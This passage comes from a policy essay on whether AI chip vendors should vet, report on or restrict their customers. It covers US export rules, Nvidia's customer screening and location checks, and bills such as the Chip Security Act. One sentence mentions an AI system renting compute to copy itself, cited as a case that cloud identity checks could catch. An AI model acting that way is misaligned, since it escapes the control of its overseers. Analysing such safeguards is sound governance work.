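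The Chinese company receiving the chips must also have its own procedures for keeping out forbidden users, and the vendor must describe those procedures to BIS. The vendor must list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the recipient rents out the chips, the vendor must verify that models trained on them won't go to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees.

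Finally, an outside laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It checks only that the chips are no more powerful than the vendor declared, and nobody tests the models that the buyer will train on them.

In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, BIS then confirmed that a vendor needs a license to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself operates. The requirement therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. It dated from November 2023, but according to the law firm Crowell, exporters became unsure whether it still applied after BIS stopped enforcing a broader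 rule in 2025. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated on June 17, added that the requirement covers servers and other products containing the chips.

Tracing ownership takes a lot of work, and BIS has hesitated over how much of it to require. In September 2025 it extended its blacklists to unlisted companies owned by listed ones, and required exporters that know of a listed owner to find out the size of its stake. Six weeks later it suspended the change until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

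The largest extension came with the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced accelerator could generally rent one abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that gap by controlling the chips inside the data center. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a license if it knows that its accelerators will go into a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from embargoed countries or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

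In H200s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

so the 758th chip takes a provider over the line. At about 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H200s, those chips would need roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS advised extra scrutiny in 2025. The Japanese cloud company in the example could cross the threshold by renting two-fifths of its chips to a Chinese customer. It could not avoid this by splitting the chips between two sites that it runs as a single system, because the rule adds linked data centers together. A data center that takes on such customers only after buying its chips can need a license too, and existing ones have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

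Vendors that vet their customers also have to check their customers' customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's demand for "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners. This is manageable when a vendor sells to a well-known cloud provider with its own compliance department. It is much harder when the buyer is a new neocloud whose tenants change every month.

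The same rule requires a license to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The Next Web's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026) reports two exemptions. Buyers headquartered in the United States need no license if the government receives monthly reports, and the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt. Commerce may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so parts of it may change.

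### Nvidia's white list

In July 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Nvidia had cut the number of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips by more than half. The company had drawn up a new list of approved buyers and stepped up its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, the places that had featured most often in recent diversion cases. Companies left off the list can reapply if they make changes. The report attributes the move to pressure from Washington.

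The list is relevant to the safety debate because Nvidia used it to exclude companies it had previously been willing to supply, without waiting for a court or regulator to rule against each one. A vendor can evidently drop half its customers in a region and stay in business there. It is less clear how well Nvidia vets its customers. Its earlier checks were poor if most of the excluded companies deserved exclusion, and its new checks are harsh if most did not. Either way, an excluded company can appeal only to Nvidia, and defenders of the compliance view worry about this kind of private power.

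### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress would rather settle these questions by statute. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled hardware through the internet or the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republican and two Democratic senators behind the Senate's version and notes that the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects compliance to require customer verification and records of individual transactions, and expects the burden to extend from hardware makers to cloud providers.

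The bill covers much of the same ground as the November rule, but more directly. The rule applies to a cloud provider through the chips it receives, whereas the bill would bring renting out those chips under export law. A statute would also be harder for a later administration to withdraw.

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to review and potentially block government licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can already do with large arms sales. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 the following month. Vendors would still have to find out the same things about their buyers, but elected officials would have the final say on these licenses.

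Sponsors of chip bills often try to attach them to the annual defense act, because Congress passes one every year, but their record is mixed at best. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The GAIN AI Act would have made vendors offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The final defense act, which became law that December, left it out. A month later BIS included a similar condition in its rule on chips for China, requiring that sales not delay American orders. Vendors that block a bill may therefore still face similar requirements through regulation.

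### Adding "how safely" to "who" and "where"

These checks all concern security, and a company can pass them all without ever testing a model. Those who want to extend vetting start their argument from this gap.

Supporters of this view can point out that export law already makes a vendor's sale depend on what the buyer does with its models. BIS warns in its 2025 guidance that a vendor may need a license if it knows that a customer will use its chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The January rule goes further and restricts who may receive a finished model. So the government already asks vendors how their accelerators will be used, even though the chips can do any kind of arithmetic, and a question about testing would be similar.

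Red flags also suit a vendor that can't judge safety in detail. BIS expects a laser company to notice that a bakery has no obvious need for lasers, but not to understand baking. Similarly, a chip vendor would have to notice if a customer ordering tens of thousands of accelerators had published no safety policy, refused to say who tests its models, or could not explain what it changed after a serious incident. It would not have to decide whether the customer's tests were good enough. Each red flag would be a reason to question the customer, and an adequate answer would resolve it.

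The ban on self-blinding might be the most useful rule to borrow, because it keeps a vendor from benefiting from its own ignorance. If the ban covered safety, Nvidia could not tell its engineers to ignore what a customer's staff let slip about skipped tests while planning a cluster, and what the engineers heard would count as the company's knowledge. This part of the proposal is the easiest to defend because it requires no new investigation by vendors.

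The table sets some existing questions beside possible safety versions.

| Question in export vetting | Possible safety version | Why the safety version is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Who ultimately owns the buyer? | Who at the buyer can stop a training run or a release? | A job title doesn't show whether anyone would use the power |
| Does the order fit the buyer's business? | Does the buyer plan to train a frontier model? | The plan can change after delivery |
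| Can the data center run these servers? | Has an outside evaluator tested the buyer's latest model? | Specialists disagree about which tests are enough |
| Is the buyer on a government blacklist? | Has the buyer had a serious incident, and what did it change? | No official list covers careless developers |

A vendor could also limit these questions to very large customers, such as those able to pass the 10^26-operation threshold in California's SB 53. An H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and real training runs often achieve about 40% of that. On these assumptions, reaching 10^26 operations in three months takes about 32,000 H200s. Few companies place orders that large, so hospitals, universities and most start-ups would not have to answer the questions. However, a dangerous model could still come from a smaller cluster.

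Many developers rent their compute, so the vendor's direct customer is often a cloud provider that doesn't train models itself. BIS faced the same problem with Chinese users and responded by making vendors ask about their customers' customers. A safety rule could similarly make vendors require cloud providers to put the safety questions to their largest tenants. But each extra step makes the vendor rely more on what others tell it.

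### What the comparison leaves out

Export vetting works as well as it does partly because BIS decides which countries and companies are off limits, and a vendor that can't resolve its doubts can send the agency the facts and wait for an answer. No American agency does this for safety. A vendor with doubts about a developer's tests would have to decide alone, and if it refused the sale, the developer could reasonably ask what standard it had used. The lack of such an agency seems a more serious weakness than the vendor's lack of expertise, since the vendor can hire experts. An agency or independent body that accepted such cases could fix this, but vendors can't give one authority over their customers just by announcing it.

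Lying also has different consequences under the two kinds of vetting. Export law prohibits false statements in export documents, so a buyer that signs a false end-user certificate risks prosecution. A developer that exaggerates its safety testing on a vendor's questionnaire would normally only be breaching a contract, and the vendor might be reluctant to enforce it against one of its best customers.

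### Who pays for the checks

Vetting already burdens honest buyers. BIS's first red flag applies to every company that had no advanced chips before October 2022, which includes every AI start-up founded since. A few weeks of questions are a nuisance for a large company, but a new neocloud that has borrowed money to build a data center pays interest while it waits. Safety questions would add to this burden, and they would probably favor established developers, which have staff to write safety policies and lawyers to describe them, over small laboratories that may be just as careful.

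Supporters can reply that a high threshold spares most small buyers, which is a good answer to the concern about direct costs. The reply is weaker for the few newcomers trying to compete with the largest developers, since they would face the full set of questions from a supplier that also sells to their rivals and, in Nvidia's case, trains its own models.

Export vetting also treats whole regions as suspect. Under the November rule, a Brazilian hospital group that wants advanced accelerators has to wait for a license, while an American company with a data center in the same city does not. Singapore's cloud companies face the consequences of smuggling by others who worked there. BIS can defend this as a sensible use of limited attention, because it can't investigate every company. Location is easy to observe and probably predicts diversion to some degree.

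Safety vetting wouldn't need to treat regions differently, as the export rules do, because developers in any country can be careless. It would have to start with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all American companies that the export rules barely restrict, so exempting buyers with American headquarters would make it nearly worthless. Vendors might still fall back on nationality. An American sales team can easily check a published safety policy in English, but it might turn away a Thai or Brazilian developer that worked to a good local standard because its documents were unfamiliar.

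BIS's own figures give some support to the objection that vetting turns into paperwork. The agency expected the January rule to bring in 100 more license applications a year and to add 28.3 hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That is not enough time to investigate a Chinese data center's remote users. The estimate presumably covers only the time to fill in the form, but it suggests that the duty may be handled as paperwork, in which the vendor attaches a description of the customer's procedures, the customer promises that they work, and the laboratory confirms the speed of the chips.

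Paperwork can even protect the vendor more than the public. A seller may rely on what a customer tells it unless a red flag requires it to inquire further, so a file of signed certificates is a good defense when something goes wrong. A safety questionnaire could have the same effect, because a developer would tick a box saying that it tests its models and the vendor could later show that it had asked.

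A signed statement is still useful if someone can check it later. It records what the developer claimed at the time of the sale, so an investigator, a journalist or a court can compare the claim with what happened. Site visits and independent auditors, which BIS recommends for data centers, would make false answers riskier, and a vendor could choose a few large customers to check at random each year. A visit to a data center can confirm that the servers are there and switched on, but not that the developer tested a model before release. To check that, an auditor would need the developer's records and probably access to the model.

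## The view that vendors should supply records and leave judgment to others

Some people think chip vendors should report their sales instead of judging their customers, because no vendor has the files needed to audit a developer's safety tests. Vendors would report how many accelerators they sold, to whom, and where the chips went, and would help others check that the chips are still there. Governments would decide which developers to examine more closely, with help from the cloud providers that run the chips. This avoids the main objection to vetting, which is that a private company ends up deciding who may build advanced AI.

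Tax collection gives some idea of how useful such reports are. American employers tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what they paid each worker, and the agency compares that figure with the worker's tax return. The IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of wages, but about 55% of the income that nobody else reports. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so reporting probably explains a good part of the difference but not all of it. Employers file these reports without judging whether their workers are honest.

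Wage reports give the IRS exactly the information it wants, whereas a developer's stock of chips is weak evidence of how carefully it works. But a vendor's records can establish which companies have enough compute to train a very capable model. Without those records, a government depends on developers to report this themselves.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling", and that Nvidia would share information with the government. A list of Nvidia's customers and the quantities they bought would also be useful to a safety agency, but no US safety agency has the power to ask for it.

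### What each company can see

The table assumes that the developer rents its chips from a separate cloud provider.

| | Chip vendor | Cloud provider | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Those of every chip it sells | Those of every chip it owns | Usually none |
| Location | The delivery address, and later whatever inspections or software reveal | The exact building | Usually the region |
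| Size of cluster | An estimate from orders, often a plan for the largest sites | Exact | Exact for the part it rents |
| Type of workload | Little or nothing | Whether it is training a large model or serving users, in most cases | Everything |
| Model behavior | Nothing | Nothing, without the customer's code and data | What its own tests and monitoring reveal |

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia wants to know who a neocloud's customers are, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia now knows who plans to rent large amounts of compute from neoclouds, but the lists don't record what those customers go on to do with it.

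Cloud providers know more than vendors about matters that bear on safety, but vendors' records are still worth requesting, mainly because they can be used to check the providers' figures. If a provider tells the government that it operates 60,000 accelerators but the vendor's sales records show 100,000, the government knows to ask about the other 40,000. This check matters most when the provider and the developer are the same company, because there is no separate cloud provider to report on the developer.

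This approach doesn't work for every chip. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, so no vendor sells those chips to Google at arm's length. An independent count would have to come from the foundry that made them or from a design partner such as Broadcom. A reporting rule for vendors alone would therefore count Nvidia's customers well but its largest competitors poorly.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

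Much of the academic case for compute records starts from the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four features that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms: large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips from buyers, anyone can count chips and operations, and very few companies make the best chips. The records view relies on chips being easy to find and count, and leaves aside sellers' ability to withhold them. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips among other measures, warn that careless rules could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

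*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme for cloud providers based on the requirement that banks establish who their customers are. The scheme would start at a set number of total operations. Providers could apply this threshold easily because they already bill by the chip-hour and can use the chip's speed to convert chip-hours into operations. Above the threshold, a provider would verify the customer's identity, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government.

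Egan and Heim argue that cloud services are a better point of control than chip sales, because a cloud provider knows how much compute each customer uses and can end the rental at any time. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and preferred limits on the heaviest use. The American rule of November 2026 also applies only at or above a set amount of compute.

Egan and Heim make two further points that matter more now than in 2023. First, an identity check would help confirm that the customer is a real legal entity and not an AI system renting compute to copy itself. Second, the scheme might extend to hardware suppliers and to companies that train on their own chips. They leave this extension for further research, but it is the part that would apply to chip vendors.

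*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for a cloud provider. If a developer rents 30,000 accelerators to train a new model, the provider can act as a securer, protecting the model's weights from theft, and as a record keeper, logging how much compute the developer uses. It can be a verifier, confirming for example that the developer reported the training run if the law required it. In some cases it can be an enforcer, cutting off a developer that breaks the rules. Airlines already play all four roles for governments when they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

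The evidence for the third role is mixed. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably detect a large training run and measure its compute from data they already collect. Training a frontier model typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while the work of answering users' requests rises and falls with the time of day. But a provider can't confirm which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but they say this needs more research.

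So a cloud provider can identify the developers that should be examined, but somebody else has to examine them. Heim and colleagues present their scheme as an addition to rules for developers. It is most useful where developers already have a duty, as under California's SB 53, and the state wants to know whether every company with that duty has acknowledged it. Developers can evade the scheme by splitting a run among several providers, each of which sees only its own part, or by moving to a country without such rules. Heim and colleagues think it needs international adoption to succeed.

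### What became of the American reporting duties

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, put part of this into practice. It told the Commerce Department to require companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their security measures and safety test results. The department was also to require anyone who acquired or held a computing cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second to report its existence, location and computing power. The order did not require chip vendors to report their sales.

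BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 to make these reports quarterly, and estimated that no more than 15 companies would pass the thresholds. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had made the rule final.

The cloud identity rule, which Commerce proposed in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report any that trained large models capable of aiding cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues pointed out that risks could arise at home too, and wanted providers to also record American customers that used frontier-scale computing power. Commerce had not made this rule final either when Biden left office. The identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so they could have survived the change of president. In its November 2026 rule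 on remote access, BIS instead required licenses for the chips.

Opponents of reporting can say that the country tried it and a newly elected president chose to stop, which is a legitimate political decision. The scheme never had time to run as designed, so the episode doesn't show whether the reports were useful. It does show a weakness in the records view, which is that a vendor can leave judgment to others only if somebody wants the records and has the authority to act on them. A vendor could voluntarily publish totals or give them to a university or an independent institute, but few customers would welcome that without a law requiring it.

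### From chips to training runs

A government that had the records could estimate the largest model a company was able to train. The calculation needs four numbers:

Operations = chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that speed it achieves on real work, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators about as fast as an H200, each performing 10^15 operations per second. They run at 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

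100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

That is three times the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and in Biden's order. At this rate the cluster passes 10^26 in about 29 days. It would also have been exactly at the order's other threshold, since 100,000 × 10^15 is 10^20 operations per second.

The vendor knows the first two numbers and the cloud provider knows the other two. From the vendor's records alone, a government can calculate only an upper limit. At full speed, the same cluster would perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which no real run would reach. The provider's bill would show 216 million chip-hours, which allows a much better estimate but doesn't show how many models the developer trained. If the developer used a quarter of the cluster for its new model and the rest for experiments and serving customers, the run would come to about 7.8 × 10^25 operations,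 which is below the 10^26 line even though the chips and the bill are the same.

Thresholds for single models therefore have a gap. A rule that required reports only on models above 10^26 operations would not cover this model, even though the developer could have passed that threshold in a month by using its whole cluster. SB 53 works somewhat better because it applies to companies, so a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold must follow its rules. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would still cover the model.

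Lowering every threshold to 10^25 has a drawback, though. On the assumptions above, about 3,200 chips can perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. The Japanese cloud company that ordered 2,000 H200s, in the earlier example, would reach that total in about five months. A threshold at that level would cover many companies with no plans to build anything near the frontier, and better algorithms would soon make it too high again. Egan and Heim expected this and asked for a threshold that the government would review regularly.

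Better algorithms also strengthen Nvidia's complaint that compute is a poor measure of a model's risk, since they let a developer get a more capable model from the same number of operations. But this weakens the case for compute thresholds on single models more than the case for using vendors' records. A developer that divides its cluster among several projects still controls the whole cluster, so a company's total number of accelerators may be a better sign that it is near the frontier than the number of operations that went into its latest model. Vendors are well placed to supply that total, and a government could use it to decide which companies to question without treating it as a measure of how dangerous their models are.

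### Fleet Intelligence and location checks

Sales records go out of date when chips move, so the records view also requires a way to locate chips after delivery. Nvidia's tool for this is Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia to Track Chips Amid Smuggling Allegations to China* (ForkLog, 2025) relayed a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had developed technology to verify where its processors were. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free and open-source. It lets customers see all their GPUs worldwide in one place, monitor their health, and verify cryptographically that they are genuine and unaltered.

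Nvidia has since ordered neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. It checks whether chips are at their authorized sites by using server data and message travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The second method relies on the speed of light. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key of its own. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

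Greatest possible distance = 100 kilometers × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow equipment and winding cables add delay, so they can make a chip seem farther away but not nearer. A chip with a poor connection may therefore fail the check even if it is where it should be, but a smuggled chip can't pass by delaying its replies.

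Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That might not be enough to tell a data center in Singapore from one across the border in Johor, Malaysia, but it is easily enough to tell either from one in Shenzhen, and so to catch most smuggling to China.

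The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could respond from a computer near the landmark server. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond at all. This is suspicious but proves little, since some careful operators keep sensitive clusters off the internet. The tool also covers only chips on which an operator has installed it. Nvidia counts more than 100,000 of these, about as many as in the single cluster in the estimate above. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement.

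A chip's location does not show who is using it. If a Chinese company rents accelerators in Malaysia, the chips stay where they should be and would pass every location check. So would the chips of a California developer that has skipped its safety tests. Health monitoring could in principle reveal more, because readings of how busy each chip is and how much traffic it exchanges help distinguish training from other work. If Nvidia collected those readings from every large cluster, it would know almost as much about workloads as a cloud provider does. Customers would have good reason to object, since Nvidia also trains its own models.

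### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks on exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June he proposed adding a version to the annual defense bill.

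Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-center chip that leaves the United States. The mechanism has to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose from four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
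- periodic statements, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks through a landmark server, as described above, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing

Commerce could vary the choice by region and by company. It could also keep a record of each exported chip, with its location and current user, and legally require chip vendors and anyone else involved in designing, making or selling the chips to supply the information. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the burden to be small. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes that companies would have the information readily available, and that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

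Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the committee's version for being too weak. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, points out that smugglers can prepare for "periodic" inspections, and that nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice. The first deadline has grown from 180 days in the 2025 version to a year. Keeping the record of locations and users is optional for Commerce, and Rehman wants it to be compulsory because the record could one day help verify an international treaty on AI. These objections are sound, and Huizenga's amendment is looser still on one point, because it allows Commerce to make companies report chips that fail their checks, while the committee's text requires Commerce to do so.

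The amendment's most important limit for safety, which Rehman doesn't discuss, is that it rules out applying any of its requirements to chips inside the United States. This makes sense for a law against smuggling, but the record would leave out the American data centers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A government that wanted to know who could train a frontier model would have a fairly complete list of foreign clusters but would be missing the clusters most likely to produce such a model.

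In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review on November 12 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said otherwise. By Foster's account, they put nothing in writing but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview.

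This is the recollection of one man who wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. But eighteen days later the company announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use Fleet Intelligence, and it probably wouldn't have done that if it thought location checks were infeasible. Nvidia could still fairly say that checking its neocloud customers is easier than checking every exported chip, including those that pass through several resellers.

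The bill's prospects improved in early December. In November it was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the defense act. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee oversees export controls, backed a set of such measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to include three bills, and that negotiators expected to release the text within days.

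### Location checks and remote shutdown

Some policymakers have suggested that chips should contain a "kill switch", a control that lets somebody else disable them remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects the idea. It argues mainly that any such control is a vulnerability, because a hacker who gained access to it could shut down every chip that has it. Nvidia's processors run in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so the damage could be severe. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

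Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting conversations that the US government promoted in 1993. The government held copies of the keys so that authorized investigators could listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data field that gave investigators access. A user could find a fake field that passed the check by trying about 65,000 combinations, and then talk without the government being able to listen. The project soon failed. Blaze's discovery shows that such a control can have serious flaws, but this flaw let users escape the control and did not let hackers take it over. It is therefore better evidence that kill switches wouldn't work than that they would be dangerous.

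The danger argument is strong even without the Clipper Chip, but it applies much more to shutdown than to location checks. If a hacker breaks a location check, the likely result is a false address or a leaked list of where a company keeps its chips. Data-center operators have good reason to keep that list secret, but a kill switch in the wrong hands could shut down a hospital's computers. When a location check fails, someone has to ask the owner what happened, and there may be an innocent explanation, whereas a kill switch stops the chip before anyone asks. Geofencing combines the two controls by making the chip disable itself when it appears to be outside its permitted area, so a bad connection could turn off a lawful customer's servers.

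Huizenga's amendment follows this distinction. It states that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or anything else that might hinder how a chip works, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Nvidia's strongest objection therefore doesn't apply to the bill. Nvidia accepts software features such as "find my phone" because they are optional and the user controls them. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when customers could choose whether to install it. But it is no longer really optional for a foreign neocloud that has to run it and has few other places to buy comparable chips. It is still open to inspection, so it is hardly the secret backdoor that Nvidia warns about.

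Foreign customers may not find the distinction reassuring. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or disabled remotely, which Nvidia denied. Buyers who distrust the American government have some reason to fear that a location check will later become a shutdown control, because the same secure channel between chip and server could carry both.

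Foster's next proposal will not reassure them. He plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs, with a system that verifies the license before a chip can connect. An operator whose license lapsed could not use its chips, even though nobody had sent them a command to stop. Most of Nvidia's arguments against kill switches would still apply, including the risk that an attack on the licensing server would halt chips everywhere. The proposal would also go well beyond records, because whoever issues the licenses could set conditions such as safety testing.

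## The view that vendors should sell only to customers with safety commitments

In September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman proposed that the United States make safety promises a condition of buying Nvidia's chips. He had cofounded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running the start-up Inflection AI. He wanted every buyer to sign at least the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made that July, and probably more. *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’* (Gordon, 2023) relays his interview with the Financial Times, in which he called Nvidia's processors "an incredibly practical chokepoint" that would let the US impose itself on everyone else in the field.

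The commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), range from testing models before release to marking AI-generated content. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than any on the market at the time, including GPT-4. A hospital, a bank or a developer slightly behind the leaders could have signed without changing anything. The effect of Suleyman's proposal therefore depends a good deal on what "probably more" would require.

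Suleyman's company, Inflection, had already signed the commitments, so his proposal would have bound its competitors without adding to its own obligations. Nvidia, which had invested in Inflection that June, declined to comment. Eleven days after the interview appeared, Nvidia backed the same commitments for its own products.

### A law or a company policy

Suleyman asked for a law, although he put the chances of Congress passing AI legislation at "very low". A vendor could also choose to require safety commitments from its customers without a law.

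A law would bind every American vendor, so a developer that Nvidia turned away could not order from AMD instead. Officials would write the standard, and a refused buyer could challenge them in court. The government could probably require safety commitments for exports under its existing powers, but requiring them for sales inside the United States, where most frontier developers are, would almost certainly need a new statute.

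A vendor can require safety commitments in its next contract without waiting for Congress, and the requirement can cover customers at home and abroad. The vendor can also drop the requirement just as quickly, for instance after a bad quarter.

Most later proposals have been of the first kind. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, discussed chips that would stop working unless somebody renewed their operating license. Representative Bill Foster's planned bill on GPU licenses is based on a similar idea. Among vendors, Jensen Huang came closest to endorsing the idea in October, when he talked about cutting off an irresponsible developer.

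### What governments have required of large buyers

The US government has already made chip sales conditional on the buyer's conduct, mostly for security reasons. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, the Biden administration reasoned that foreign governments would accept many procedural demands to get superior American technology.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, contains the most detailed conditions. Buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries would have had fairly free access to advanced chips, and buyers in arms-embargoed countries almost none. Every other country would have been limited to 790 million TPP, the government's measure of chip performance, for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. A company that wanted to build beyond that limit could have applied to become a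 "validated end user", a pre-approved buyer that needs no license for each order. By the end of 2025, such a company could have held up to 1.5825 billion TPP in one country, or about 100,000 H200s.

In return, it had to accept 19 numbered conditions. Some were very specific:

- no windows in the rooms where the servers stand
- guards on patrol around the clock, or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time
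- a report every six months on how many chips the company had, of which types and where
- an accredited outside assessor to certify the security controls every year
- no use of the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses

The company had to monitor its own compliance, tell BIS about any failure, and keep records for five years. If it broke the conditions, it could lose its status in one country or worldwide.

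None of the 19 conditions required a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to hold one back. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS had described the rule as serving buyers willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations", but nearly all the conditions were about security. They overlapped with safety mainly in protecting model weights. A company had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated machines and narrow any interface through which someone could copy them out within six months. But the rule exempted the intentional publication of weights, so a company could have complied and still posted a dangerous model online for anyone to download.

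The rule barely had a chance to work. Exporters were due to start complying with most of it on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule of November 19, 2026 formally rescinded most of the earlier rule, including the controls on model weights, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach over chips made abroad with American technology.

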